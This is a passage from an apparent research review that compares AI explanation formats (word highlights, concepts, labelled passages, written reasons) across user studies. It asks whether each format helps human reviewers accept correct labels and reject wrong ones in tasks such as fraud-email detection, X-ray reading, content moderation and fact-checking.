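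The researchers coded the answers from −2 (strongly favours highlights) to +2 (strongly favours language) and grouped them into six qualities. The effect size *d* is the average score divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers vary.

| Quality | Average | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
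| Decision support | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

By convention, an effect size of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so participants clearly preferred the written explanations. In their comments, many called the highlights arbitrary or hard to follow, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". Some complained that the written explanations were wordy or repetitive, and several wanted short explanations combined with a few highlights. A few preferred highlights for speed.

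ChatGPT labelled one positive review of a bath toy fake partly because the writer had bought the toy for a daughter at Christmas and also for a son's birthday, which ChatGPT called a contradiction. It is easy to see why people liked reasons like this, because a reader can quickly confirm that the review mentions both gifts, whereas highlighted words alone give them less to check. But a parent can buy the same toy for two children, so mentioning both gifts is a poor reason to call the review fake. The study didn't measure whether participants noticed this.

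The study also could not show whether participants would have caught a wrong label, because ChatGPT had labelled all six reviews correctly. Even "decision support" was only a rating of how helpful people thought an explanation was. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceptions, and claim only that written reasons suit this task.

The six results also overlap more than they appear to in the table. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of .99, and trust and decision support had one of .96. People seem to have reported the same overall impression on several measures. Only mental effort was weakly correlated with the others, at .21 to .35. The study therefore supports roughly two findings, that people liked the written explanations much more and that they found them somewhat less tiring.

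The statistical tests have a further problem. With 166 people and six reviews, there were 996 sets of ratings, and the researchers treated all of them as independent. Someone who dislikes highlights will dislike them six times. In the worst case, where each person gives exactly the same answer to every review, the study has only 166 independent answers. The smallest test statistic would then shrink from 20.97 to

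20.97 / √6 ≈ 8.6

which is still far beyond anything chance would produce. So the mistake exaggerates the precision of the results without changing their direction. That every participant saw the same six reviews is a greater limitation, because recruiting more people can't show whether the preference would hold for other reviews.

Most importantly for verification, the two explanations came from different models. The highlights showed which words influenced a fake-review classifier from earlier research. They were computed by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the classifier's output score backwards through the network and divides it among the words. ChatGPT explained its own label and had no access to the classifier's computation. Naveed and colleagues prompted it to reason with the cues from the interviews, and they say they did not intend the prompt to reproduce a classifier's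 decision logic.

Participants who found the highlights arbitrary may therefore have been criticising the other classifier rather than the format. If that classifier relied on odd words, accurate highlights would have looked odd, and a fluent explanation that omitted those words would have hidden a real fault. To test the format, the researchers would have needed both highlights and semantic explanations for the same model's predictions, including some wrong ones.

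### Clinicians who had to reject wrong advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), a medical study, did include wrong labels. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. An AI suggested one finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 percent of the time. The participants decided whether the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present.

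Participants saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The same image network made all the suggestions, but the researchers told participants they were using four different AI systems so that their opinion of one wouldn't carry over to the next. Each person saw about six wrong suggestions per condition, which gave the study roughly 510 judgements of wrong advice per condition, more than most studies of explanations have.

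Written explanations led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heatmap reduced this over-reliance, and the two together were more useful than either alone. So the clinicians were worst at resisting wrong advice when they had written explanations, the format that the fake-review participants liked best.

The way the system wrote its explanations may be part of the reason. It had learned from real radiology reports, and it predicted a finding before writing a justification for it. Even when the prediction was wrong, it still justified it in the language of a radiologist. Kayser and colleagues also cite research suggesting that human-like language makes people rely on AI more.

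Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, so the researchers could judge the explanations separately from the AI's predictions. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and gave poor explanations. Clinicians did better than with the suggestion alone, because the poor explanations helped them notice the mistake. In another case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave explanations that the radiologists rated highly, and these misled clinicians into agreeing. Poor explanations also made clinicians doubt the AI when it was right.

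The misleading cases resemble the mileage email, where the reason was true but the label was wrong. Making explanations more accurate won't solve this, since these explanations persuade people because they are accurate. Explanations are most useful when they are good for correct predictions and visibly bad for wrong ones, but a developer can't easily arrange that.

Heatmaps could help more with X-rays than with emails, because a heatmap can direct a non-specialist to a faint shadow they would have missed, while the reviewer of a short email can already see every word. The participants also rated each explanation's usefulness during the task, which probably made them read the explanations more closely than they would in a busy clinic. The over-reliance on text seems more likely to carry over to emails than the benefit of the heatmap, since sentences can make a wrong label sound reasonable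 in any subject.

*Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) also found that people performed better when graphical explanations were combined with text, audio or both than with graphical explanations alone. This result and the fake-review participants' requests for a hybrid suggest that developers may not have to choose one format. But a combination also gives people more information, so its success doesn't show that either format is better.

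### Disinformation

Research on disinformation is closer to the work of a text reviewer. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) studied the task with experts and lay people in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*. A companion paper, *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations* (2024), describes a test with 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Explanations made the AI system seem more useful, understandable and trustworthy. As with the fake reviews, these opinions don't show that anyone caught more false labels.

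Later work by Vera Schmitt gives more reason for doubt. According to BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, explanations did not consistently improve the accuracy of people checking facts with an AI, and sometimes made them overconfident. People also interpreted free-text explanations in more varied ways. They often asked for information about the source's credibility, the publication date and the citations. Fact-checkers may need this information most, but neither highlights nor concepts computed from the text can supply it.

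### The comparison that is missing

No study seems to have shown one group of reviewers single words that explain a text classifier's labels, shown another group phrases, concepts or sentences computed from the same classifier, and counted how many wrong labels each group rejected.

Several studies use part of this design. The sentiment experiment by Bansal and colleagues, described earlier, kept the classifier fixed and scored people's decisions, but a researcher chose the longer phrases by hand, so the phrases didn't explain the classifier. Sun compares single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases on the same fact-checking tasks, finding the phrase pairs by mapping how strongly the tokens interact and looking for clusters in that map. This varies the unit of explanation cleanly, but Sun compares properties of the explanations rather than reviewers' decisions.

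*Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) includes two user studies in which highlighted pairs of phrases help people find differences in meaning between a text and its translation. The model compares two texts instead of labelling one. A highlighted pair can contain the whole error, such as "three days" in one language and "three weeks" in the other. A reviewer of a single email has no second text to compare it with.

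Feldhus and colleagues have published their explanations, including those for the classifier's mistakes, so their materials would be a good starting point for the missing study. Researchers could show people the predicted label with each text and ask them to accept or reject it, instead of asking them to guess it. They would need a label-only group and far more than ten participants. They should also separate the paragraphs in which the language model questions the prediction from those in which it only describes the scores. Otherwise, a benefit from the language model's second opinion could be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation format.

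The existing studies measured the following:

| Study | Explanations compared | Participants | What the study measured | Did people judge labels that could be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Two kinds of pixel highlights; no group with concept scores | 50 | Which cue people thought the network used | No |
| *CRAFT* | Heatmaps and discovered concepts | Online participants | Predicting the model's output on new images | No |
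| Rajagopal and colleagues, ratings | Phrases, word highlights and influential training examples | 14 | Adequacy, understandability and trust | No, they saw the true label |
| Rajagopal and colleagues, simulation | Phrases and no explanation | 3 | Predicting the model's output | No |
| Feldhus and colleagues | Heatmaps, selected passages, templates and GPT-3.5's wording | 10 | Predicting the model's output, helpfulness and ease of understanding | No, but they predicted wrong outputs |
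| Robbemond and colleagues | Graphical explanations, text, audio and combinations | Users of a decision aid | Performance with the AI's help | Not reported separately here |
| Kayser and colleagues | Heatmaps, sentences, both and neither | 85 | Agreement with right and wrong findings, and usefulness | Yes, for X-rays |
| *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations* | AI system with explanation features | 433 | Perceived usefulness, understandability and trust, within a wider framework | Opinions are the reported result |
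| Naveed and colleagues | Word highlights and written reasons from different models | 166 | Preference on six qualities | No, all labels were correct |

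## Whether concepts and labelled passages help reviewers catch wrong predictions

A few studies have scored the decisions people made when shown concepts or labelled passages, instead of asking for their opinions. None had a group that saw word highlights alone, so these studies can show whether a semantic explanation beats a bare label or no help, but not whether it beats highlights.

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. Their 705 participants made 6,959 decisions, about half on emails and half on photos of birds. Each person classified ten items. The AI labelled eight of them correctly and two wrongly, so it was right 80 percent of the time. There were four conditions:

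- **No support:** people saw only the item.
- **Label only:** people also saw the AI's label.
- **Fixed concepts:** people saw the label and six boxes showing which concepts the AI had detected.
- **Changeable concepts:** people could also click a box to switch a concept on or off and see whether the label changed.

Participants did not learn whether their answers were correct. The researchers warned everyone who had AI help that the system made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the five most accurate participants in each condition.

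### Fraudulent emails

In the email study, 363 people judged whether messages were fraudulent or legitimate:

| Condition | Correct on all emails | Correct on emails the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | Similar to fixed concepts |
| Label only | 81% | 55% |
| Fixed concepts | 83% | 68% |
| Changeable concepts | 83% | Between label only and fixed concepts |

All three groups with AI help did better overall than people without it, and the three did not differ reliably from one another. On the overall figures alone, the concepts seem to have added nothing to the label. Yet on the emails that the AI got wrong, people with fixed concepts were right 13 points more often than people with the label only. The overall figure hides this because only a fifth of the emails were wrongly labelled:

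0.2 × 13 = 2.6 points

The overall scores imply that when the AI was right, people were correct on (81 − 0.2 × 55) / 0.8 = 87.5 percent of emails with the label only and (83 − 0.2 × 68) / 0.8 ≈ 87 percent with fixed concepts. So with fixed concepts, people rejected more wrong labels without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. Their *d*′, a signal-detection measure of how well they told wrong labels from correct ones, rose from about 1.3 to 1.6, so they weren't just more suspicious.

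This is the best evidence so far that concepts can help someone catch a text classifier's mistakes, but it is fragile. Each group judged fewer than 200 wrong labels, but a difference of this size calls for about 216, even if all the judgements are independent. After correction for the 12 comparisons that Bogani and colleagues made, the *p*-value was .047, just under the usual limit of .05. Small studies that narrowly detect an effect tend to overestimate it, so the true gain is probably less than 13 points.

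The group with changeable concepts saw the same boxes and could do more with them, yet they were not reliably better than the label-only group at catching errors, which is another reason for doubt.

People without any AI support did about as well on these emails as people with fixed concepts. The wrong label may have misled people who would have answered correctly on their own, and the concepts may have offset this effect, though the gap between no support and label only could be due to chance. An organisation that has already decided to show reviewers the label would still benefit from adding the concepts, but the result doesn't show that concepts reveal mistakes an unaided reader would miss.

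The instructions could also account for some of the gain. Both concept groups read a list that defined each concept and gave the label it pointed to, for example that a request to open an attachment suggests fraud. The label-only group got no such list. The list might have taught people to spot fraud better even without the boxes.

The choice of emails also matters, because all the errors came from six of the classifier's mistakes that the researchers picked by hand. They also removed the senders' addresses, which would have let people ignore the concepts. Removing them made the test cleaner but probably exaggerated how much the concepts would help in real reviewing.

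The study had no highlights group, so it can't show that the gain depended on concepts. Highlights might have worked as well if people had received the same lesson, or if the benefit came from rereading the email. Highlights made no difference to accuracy in the earlier experiment on toxic comments, but that experiment's task and classifier were too different for a direct comparison.

### Concepts that people could change

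In the bird study, 342 people decided whether each photo showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. They had seen three example photos of each species. The six concepts were visible features such as a striped chest or a white throat.

| Condition | All birds | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Fixed concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
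| Changeable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures follow from the other two columns and could be off by four or five points because of rounding.

Both concept groups did significantly better overall than the unaided group, but the label-only group did not. The improvement came entirely from birds that the AI had labelled correctly. On the wrongly labelled birds, the unaided group had the highest score, though no difference between groups was statistically significant. The fixed concepts had helped people catch errors in emails but showed no sign of doing so with birds.

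Changing concepts should have been much more useful for birds than for emails, because of where the classifiers' mistakes came from. Bogani and colleagues tested what each predictor would do if it received the correct concepts instead of the detected ones:

| Classifier | Accuracy with detected concepts | Accuracy with correct concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 92.3% | 93% |
| Birds | 81.4% | 100% |

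A wrong bird label always meant that the detector had got a feature wrong, so someone who corrected all six boxes would get the right species. Correcting the concepts for emails would have left the classifier about as inaccurate as before. A fraudulent email can have a calm, businesslike tone and no deadline, so its label can be wrong even when the concepts are right.

People's behaviour fits this explanation. In the bird study, they changed 33 percent of the wrongly detected concepts but only 5 percent of the correct ones. They classified 88 percent of birds correctly when they had changed at least one concept and 79 percent when they had changed none. With emails, the figures were 82 and 83 percent, so changing concepts made no apparent difference.

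However, 30 of the 86 people who could change the bird concepts never did, about the same share as in the email study. When Bogani and colleagues excluded those 30, the remaining 56 were 86 percent accurate, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79 percent (*p* = .049). All 86 together were 83 percent accurate, which was not significantly different from the label-only group.

Leaving out the 30 people who never clicked the boxes introduces self-selection, because those who did click may have been more careful in general. The averages imply that the 30 were right about 77 percent of the time. The label-only group presumably contained similar people, but nobody could identify and remove them, so the comparison is between a self-selected group and a full one.

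Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, since excluding the same kind of participant from the email study didn't produce a comparable improvement. This supports their view but isn't conclusive, because care may help more with an unfamiliar bird than with an email. Their comparison of decisions people made with and without changing concepts is better evidence. It accounts for differences between people, and the advantage remained when they excluded those who never clicked. Even so, people may have changed concepts mostly on the birds with the most obvious mistakes, which they would have classified correctly anyway.

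It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from catching errors. Leaving out the people who never clicked raised accuracy from 60 to 65 percent on wrongly labelled birds and from 89 to 91 percent on correctly labelled ones. Bogani and colleagues say the first change was the main reason for the improvement. But four-fifths of the birds had correct labels, so the smaller change contributed more to the average:

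0.2 × 5 = 1.0 point from wrong labels

0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points from correct labels

Compared with the label-only group, the people who used the controls were significantly better only on correctly labelled birds.

The bird study also excluded an unusual number of participants, 209 of 551, nearly all for failing an attention check. Of the 196 who failed, 130 were in the group without support and only 9 were in the group with changeable concepts. The exclusions therefore selected more strongly for attentive people in the unaided group. If attentive people also classify birds better, this would have made the benefit of AI help look smaller than it was.

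Wrong concepts may make people less likely to follow a correct label. In an exploratory analysis, each wrong concept reduced the odds of following a correct label by about 28 percent among people who could not change the concepts, with no such drop among people who could. The difference between the groups was barely significant, but the drop in the first group could be chance, and no correctly labelled bird had more than two wrong concepts. If the effect is real, letting people correct wrong concepts helps them stay with correct labels.

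Nobody in the bird study saw highlighted regions of the photos. A heatmap on the chest might have drawn people's attention to the stripes just as well as a box named "striped chest" did. But people can't switch off a concept in a heatmap, so it couldn't have shown them that the missing stripes determined the label.

### Doctors and blackjack players

The blackjack and dermatology studies by Furby and colleagues also scored people's decisions. Half of the 104 blackjack players had an AI that was 99 percent accurate and half had one that was 81 percent accurate. The concepts described the cards on the table, such as the total of the player's hand. Players chose the recommended textbook move this often:

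| What players saw | More accurate AI | Less accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Each of these groups had 13 people. With both AIs combined, the benefit of concepts was significant (*p* = .042), but only in a one-tailed test, which does not test whether concepts make people do worse. An ordinary two-tailed test would roughly double the *p*-value.

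The gain was larger with the AI that rarely made mistakes, and players who saw concepts agreed with the AI more often. So the concepts seem to have made players more likely to take good advice, much as in the bird task. The scores don't show whether players got better at rejecting bad advice.

Being able to change the concepts didn't clearly help. With the less accurate AI, players who used the controls made the right move 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 75.7 percent for those who had the controls but ignored them. With the more accurate AI, the players who ignored them did slightly better. Neither comparison involves more than 13 people, and the players chose whether to use the controls. Bogani and colleagues also criticise the controls for using sliders even for facts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten. It is unclear what setting such a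 slider to 0.6 would mean.

In the dermatology study, the 12 doctors and trainees each judged ten photos, of which the AI got 70 percent right. All of them could see and change the concepts, and half also saw heatmaps. Those with heatmaps were right 81.7 percent of the time (49 of 60 diagnoses), and those without were right 75.0 percent of the time (45 of 60). With so few diagnoses, the difference could easily be chance.

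This experiment came closest to testing highlights, but it can't compare them with concepts because nobody saw a heatmap without concepts. If the gain is real, it suggests that people benefit from seeing where a concept is, as they did with *CRAFT*'s image concepts.

When doctors changed a concept, they agreed with the AI's first diagnosis 66 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent when they left the concepts alone. Furby and colleagues take this as evidence that changing concepts brings people's trust closer to the AI's actual accuracy of 70 percent. But doctors may have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the AI. Their own accuracy was almost the same whether or not they changed a concept, at 78.6 and 78.0 percent.

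Judging by the overall figures, the doctors accepted about nine in ten correct diagnoses and rejected about half of the wrong ones. Every doctor saw concepts, so the study can't show whether they would have caught more or fewer errors with the diagnosis alone.

### When concepts might help

Bogani and colleagues draw three conditions from their two experiments. They think concepts are more likely to improve decisions when:

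- people are unsure of the right answer themselves
- the concepts are objective and easy to recognise
- people actually use the controls

These conditions fit the bird study well. The task was unfamiliar, a striped chest is easy to see, and the people who clicked the boxes did best. But the conditions don't fit the one significant gain in catching errors, which came with emails. That task was familiar, and people chose the highest confidence rating for a quarter of their answers. The concepts were so vague that the researchers disagreed about them, and the participants who improved couldn't change them.

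The conditions are therefore better read as a hypothesis about when concepts raise overall accuracy. The two experiments can't separate the conditions' effects, because the birds differed from the emails in familiarity, clarity of concepts and type of material all at once. Researchers could test clarity alone by using the same emails with two lists of concepts, one with vague items like "operational tone" and one with clear items like "asks for login details".

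An employer partly controls the third condition. A fraud team could require reviewers to confirm each concept before choosing a label. If half the team worked without the requirement, this would also remove the self-selection problem. However, it would take more time, and some reviewers might confirm every concept without looking.

Using the controls may also lower people's opinion of the AI. In both experiments, participants who had changed concepts rated the AI lower than the label-only group did when asked whether it was better than a novice. The groups did not differ on the other seven trust questions. Someone who has just watched the AI miss a striped chest has good reason to think less of it, though Bogani and colleagues present the lower rating as a possible drawback.

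### Labelled passages and professional moderators

Most studies of content moderation recruit members of the public. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, worked with 25 professional moderators from the social platform Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three settings:

- **Post only:** the moderator saw just the post.
- **Policy text:** the moderator also saw the general rule that the post supposedly broke.
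- **Labelled passages:** colours marked parts of the post, and a legend gave the role of each part.

For a post calling immigrants parasites, for example, the labels would mark "immigrants" as the target and protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The policy text would give the rule against comparing protected groups to insects, without showing which words broke it.

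Calabrese and colleagues created these explanations from human annotators' labels and deliberately added errors, because the best classifier available at the time was too inaccurate. In each setting, 80 percent of the posts were hateful and had a correct explanation, 10 percent were hateful but had a wrong explanation, and 10 percent broke no rule but had an explanation suggesting that they did.

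Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on each post. Labelled passages saved 1.34 seconds per post (7.4 percent), or about 18 minutes over 800 posts. The policy text saved no time, presumably because professional moderators already know the rules.

The effect on speed varied widely between moderators. With labelled passages, nine became significantly faster, 13 didn't change and three became slower. The three who became slower had all started with that setting. About half of the moderators said the posts were unlike those they usually review, so these three may have needed time to get used to the posts.

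Faster decisions didn't lead to more mistakes. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the harmless posts presented as violations or the hateful posts with wrong explanations. It is reassuring that the wrong explanations didn't noticeably mislead the moderators, but the correct ones didn't make them more accurate either.

The moderators may have resisted error because they were experienced and had been told to judge the post instead of the explanation. They also saw hundreds of posts in each setting, so they had many chances to notice that the labels were sometimes wrong, and some complained about it afterwards. New reviewers might be easier to mislead.

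Another weakness is that the study measured the moderators' accuracy against crowd workers' labels, whereas a platform would normally treat its moderators' decisions as the standard. When a moderator disagreed with the label, the moderator may have been right.

In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 moderators preferred labelled passages. Fifteen said they had used them consistently, compared with two for the policy text. Their preference matched the gain in speed but was a poor guide to accuracy, which didn't improve. Some said they still had to read the whole post for context.

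The moderators' result shows that an explanation tied to the post is quicker to use than a general rule, but not that naming the target or the type of abuse made it quicker. Calabrese and colleagues had no group that saw the same passages in colour without the role labels, so the colour alone may have saved the time. Plain highlights had also saved time in the earlier study of toxic comments.

Labelled passages did improve accuracy in *PiMRef*'s small study of phishing emails. The ten people who saw them were significantly more accurate than the ten who saw plain emails, and took about 13.5 seconds less per email. But the study counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so some of the gain could come from people being more willing to give a definite answer. It also reported accuracy for all ten emails together, so it is unclear whether people would reject a false warning. As with the moderators,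 nobody saw highlights without the role labels.

### Arguments for more than one label

A reviewer who sees evidence for only one label has to think of the alternatives on their own. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested a display that shows those alternatives. They asked 450 people to report illegal posts on a simulated social media feed and to choose the provision of German criminal law that each post broke. This is harder than calling a post toxic, because a post can be illegal under one provision and only appear to violate another.

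One group had no AI help, another saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. Each person with AI help got correct assistance on one illegal post and deliberately wrong assistance on another. The wrong provisions were either close to the right one, related but too broad, or irrelevant.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for several provisions chose the right one more often than people who saw a single suggestion. Their mistakes were also legally closer to the correct answer. The advantage was clearest when the AI made a plausible mistake by choosing a similar provision or one that was too broad. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was correct, but it didn't improve the reasons people wrote in their reports and sometimes made them worse.

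The suggestion always came with a rationale, so the experiment can't show how people would have done with the label alone. It also had no highlights group. The benefit may come from presenting alternatives rather than from expressing them as arguments. Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar with highlights, colouring the evidence for both positive and negative sentiment, and found no significant gain in accuracy. With coloured words, readers have to work out the case for the second label themselves, whereas the legal arguments state it. Researchers would have to test both kinds of display on the same posts to find out whether this explains the different results.

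## Explanations written as sentences or reasoning steps

A list of concepts can record that the mailbox notice claims to come from an IT service desk and that it asks for a password. It takes a sentence to explain that these two facts conflict, because a real service desk wouldn't ask for a password. A sentence can also state an exception, such as that the new mileage rates apply immediately but the recipient has weeks to return the form.

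Most written explanations are also arguments for an answer. If a classifier labels the mileage email fraudulent and someone asks a language model to explain why, the language model will probably mention the attachment and the word "immediately" and leave out the generous deadline. Sun distinguishes ordinary written explanations from chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a language model writes out before it answers, but either can persuade a reader who doesn't check anything.

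### Persuasive when right and when wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use facts from Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. For each claim, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, read ten Wikipedia passages and explained in a short paragraph whether the claim was true. It was right about 78 percent of the claims.

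| What people saw | Correct where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Correct where it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were right 74 percent of the time with the explanation and 73 percent with the passages, and they took less than half as long with the explanation. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. As with Highlighted Chain of Thought, people's average accuracy depends on how often the model is right. In this study, the explanation and the passages lead to equal accuracy when the model is right about 70 percent of the time.

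When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7 percent) was that it contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and had a grave in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then said that he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a Bronx cemetery. Newer models presumably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers with fewer signs that an explanation is wrong.

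Showing people arguments for both answers reduced over-reliance, but it also made them less accurate when the single explanation would have been right. Weighting the two columns by how often ChatGPT was right gives an overall accuracy of about 69 percent, lower than with the single explanation. People often had no way to choose between the arguments. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers by number of wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated "third", its argument against gave "fifth", and people would have needed a source to tell which was true.

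The experiment had no label-only group, so much of the persuasive effect of ChatGPT's explanations may have come from the labels they contained. Each group also made only about 70 judgements on claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

### Stating what a post implies

A toxic post may contain no toxic words and instead rely on a stereotype that the reader has to fill in, so a highlighting method has nothing obvious to mark. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a sentence stating the stereotype would help. In the study, 454 crowdworkers acted as moderators for 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were toxic but looked harmless, and ten were harmless but looked toxic.

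One group of participants saw only the posts, and another also saw which group each post supposedly targeted. The other two saw the targeted group and the implied stereotype, written either by GPT-3.5 or by experts. For a harmless post, the explanation said why it was harmless, for example that it "uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

On the subtly toxic posts, expert-written explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and machine-written ones by 2.4. GPT-3.5 had judged only 60 percent of these posts correctly. It explained one toxic post as harmless, and 39.8 percent of the people who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 percent of those who saw no explanation. But on a post that stereotyped transgender people, which 60.3 percent of participants failed to flag without an explanation, both kinds of explanation raised accuracy by about 20 points.

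The experts were the researchers, who had also chosen the posts and knew the right answers. Their result is therefore an upper limit on what a system could achieve with this format. Even so, participants judged only 64.1 percent of the subtly toxic posts correctly when the researchers grouped the four possible decisions into toxic or harmless. Many people evidently read a correct account of the stereotype and still disagreed that the post was toxic.

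These explanations also reveal the label, since the writer gives a stereotype only for posts they consider toxic. The group that saw only the target's name provides a partial check on this effect, because the name revealed the label too. Like the readers of full explanations, these participants took about four seconds longer per post than people without help, but they were no more accurate than people without help. More of them also found the task mentally demanding (56 percent, compared with 41 percent of those who read full explanations). Naming the target is much like showing a single concept, so this is some evidence that people benefit when the relation is stated. With machine-written sentences, however, the benefit was small.

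### Why people turned to the evidence

In January, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, reported a larger fact-checking experiment in which participants could check the explanations against their sources. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. They saw a language model's verdict (true or false), its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened the documents behind the verdict. The model was wrong about half of the claims. There were three groups:

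- **Verdict explanation** (69 people): numbered reasons for the verdict that quoted or summarised the documents.
- **Uncertainty explanation** (70 people): numbered points on where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted, and how this affected the model's certainty.
- **No explanation** (69 people): a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty.

For each claim, participants had five minutes to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

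| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Reported using the documents | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Reported using the explanation | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |

Across all three groups, people followed correct advice 73.4 percent of the time and wrong advice 35.7 percent of the time, with no significant differences between groups. These rates imply a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 1.0 in every group, so the explanations did not change how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones. People still found the verdict explanations more useful than the bare restatement.

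The documents were the most widely used source of information. Only three people never opened one, and 64 percent opened both documents for every claim. People used them partly because they were a click away in the same window and partly because they distrusted the system. Those who trusted it less reported using the documents more and the explanations less, and one wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". People who had explanations opened fewer documents, presumably because the explanation sometimes seemed to be enough, but they opened the documents when it seemed insufficient or flawed.

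One of the uncertainty explanations concerned the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as its construction had used. A document began by denying that a professor had said this, but the explanation quoted only the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from the denial and listed them as agreeing with the claim. This is the same problem as with "not good", but here it occurs in a fluent sentence. A reader who opens the document will see the "No" at the start.

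The design favoured the documents in some ways. They were short, and the instructions described them as reasonably reliable. "Do more research" was also an easy choice for anyone in doubt, whereas a moderator usually has to choose a label. Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they reduced over-reliance. The researchers also hid the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of credibility instead.

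### Why the passages helped in one study and not the other

Si and colleagues also showed explanations beside their sources, with citations linking the two, yet people were right on only 43 percent of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. The amount of reading may explain the difference. Their participants had ten passages averaging 188 words each, and for nearly a fifth of the claims the passages lacked some of the evidence needed. Participants in the 2026 study had two documents, and the explanations referred to particular phrases in them. Explanations written as sentences seem to help when readers can easily trace each statement to the text, and otherwise seem mainly to make the answer more convincing. This is still a hypothesis, because the two studies also differed in their claims, models and the choices they offered.

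Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to testing it in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They built an assistant that splits a sentence into separate factual claims, searches the web for each one, selects quotes, reasons about them and gives a rating. They varied which parts of this output people saw while checking the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its reasoning, ratings and confidence. Showing only the search results and quotes did not cause this overreliance, and it helped people when the assistant was right without doing harm when it was wrong.

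The researchers let the AI rate the sentences it was confident about and gave people the 280 it was least confident about. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and unaided people were right 71.3 percent of the time. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was 87.7 percent accurate. Dividing the work this way raised accuracy to 89.3 percent when people worked unaided and 91.3 percent when they had the quotes. As people gained practice, however, the quotes stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate. An experienced fraud reviewer might therefore gain little from an explanation that helps a new one.

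Links may help even when few people follow them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Warren and colleagues note that participants in that study clicked a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time, so they may have been responding to how credible the source looked.

### Arguments that readers cannot check

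In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They deliberately chose problems too hard for most participants to solve, so that participants could not check the answers. The model had answered half of the problems correctly. Each condition had 25 people, who judged eight answers each.

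| What people saw with the question | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

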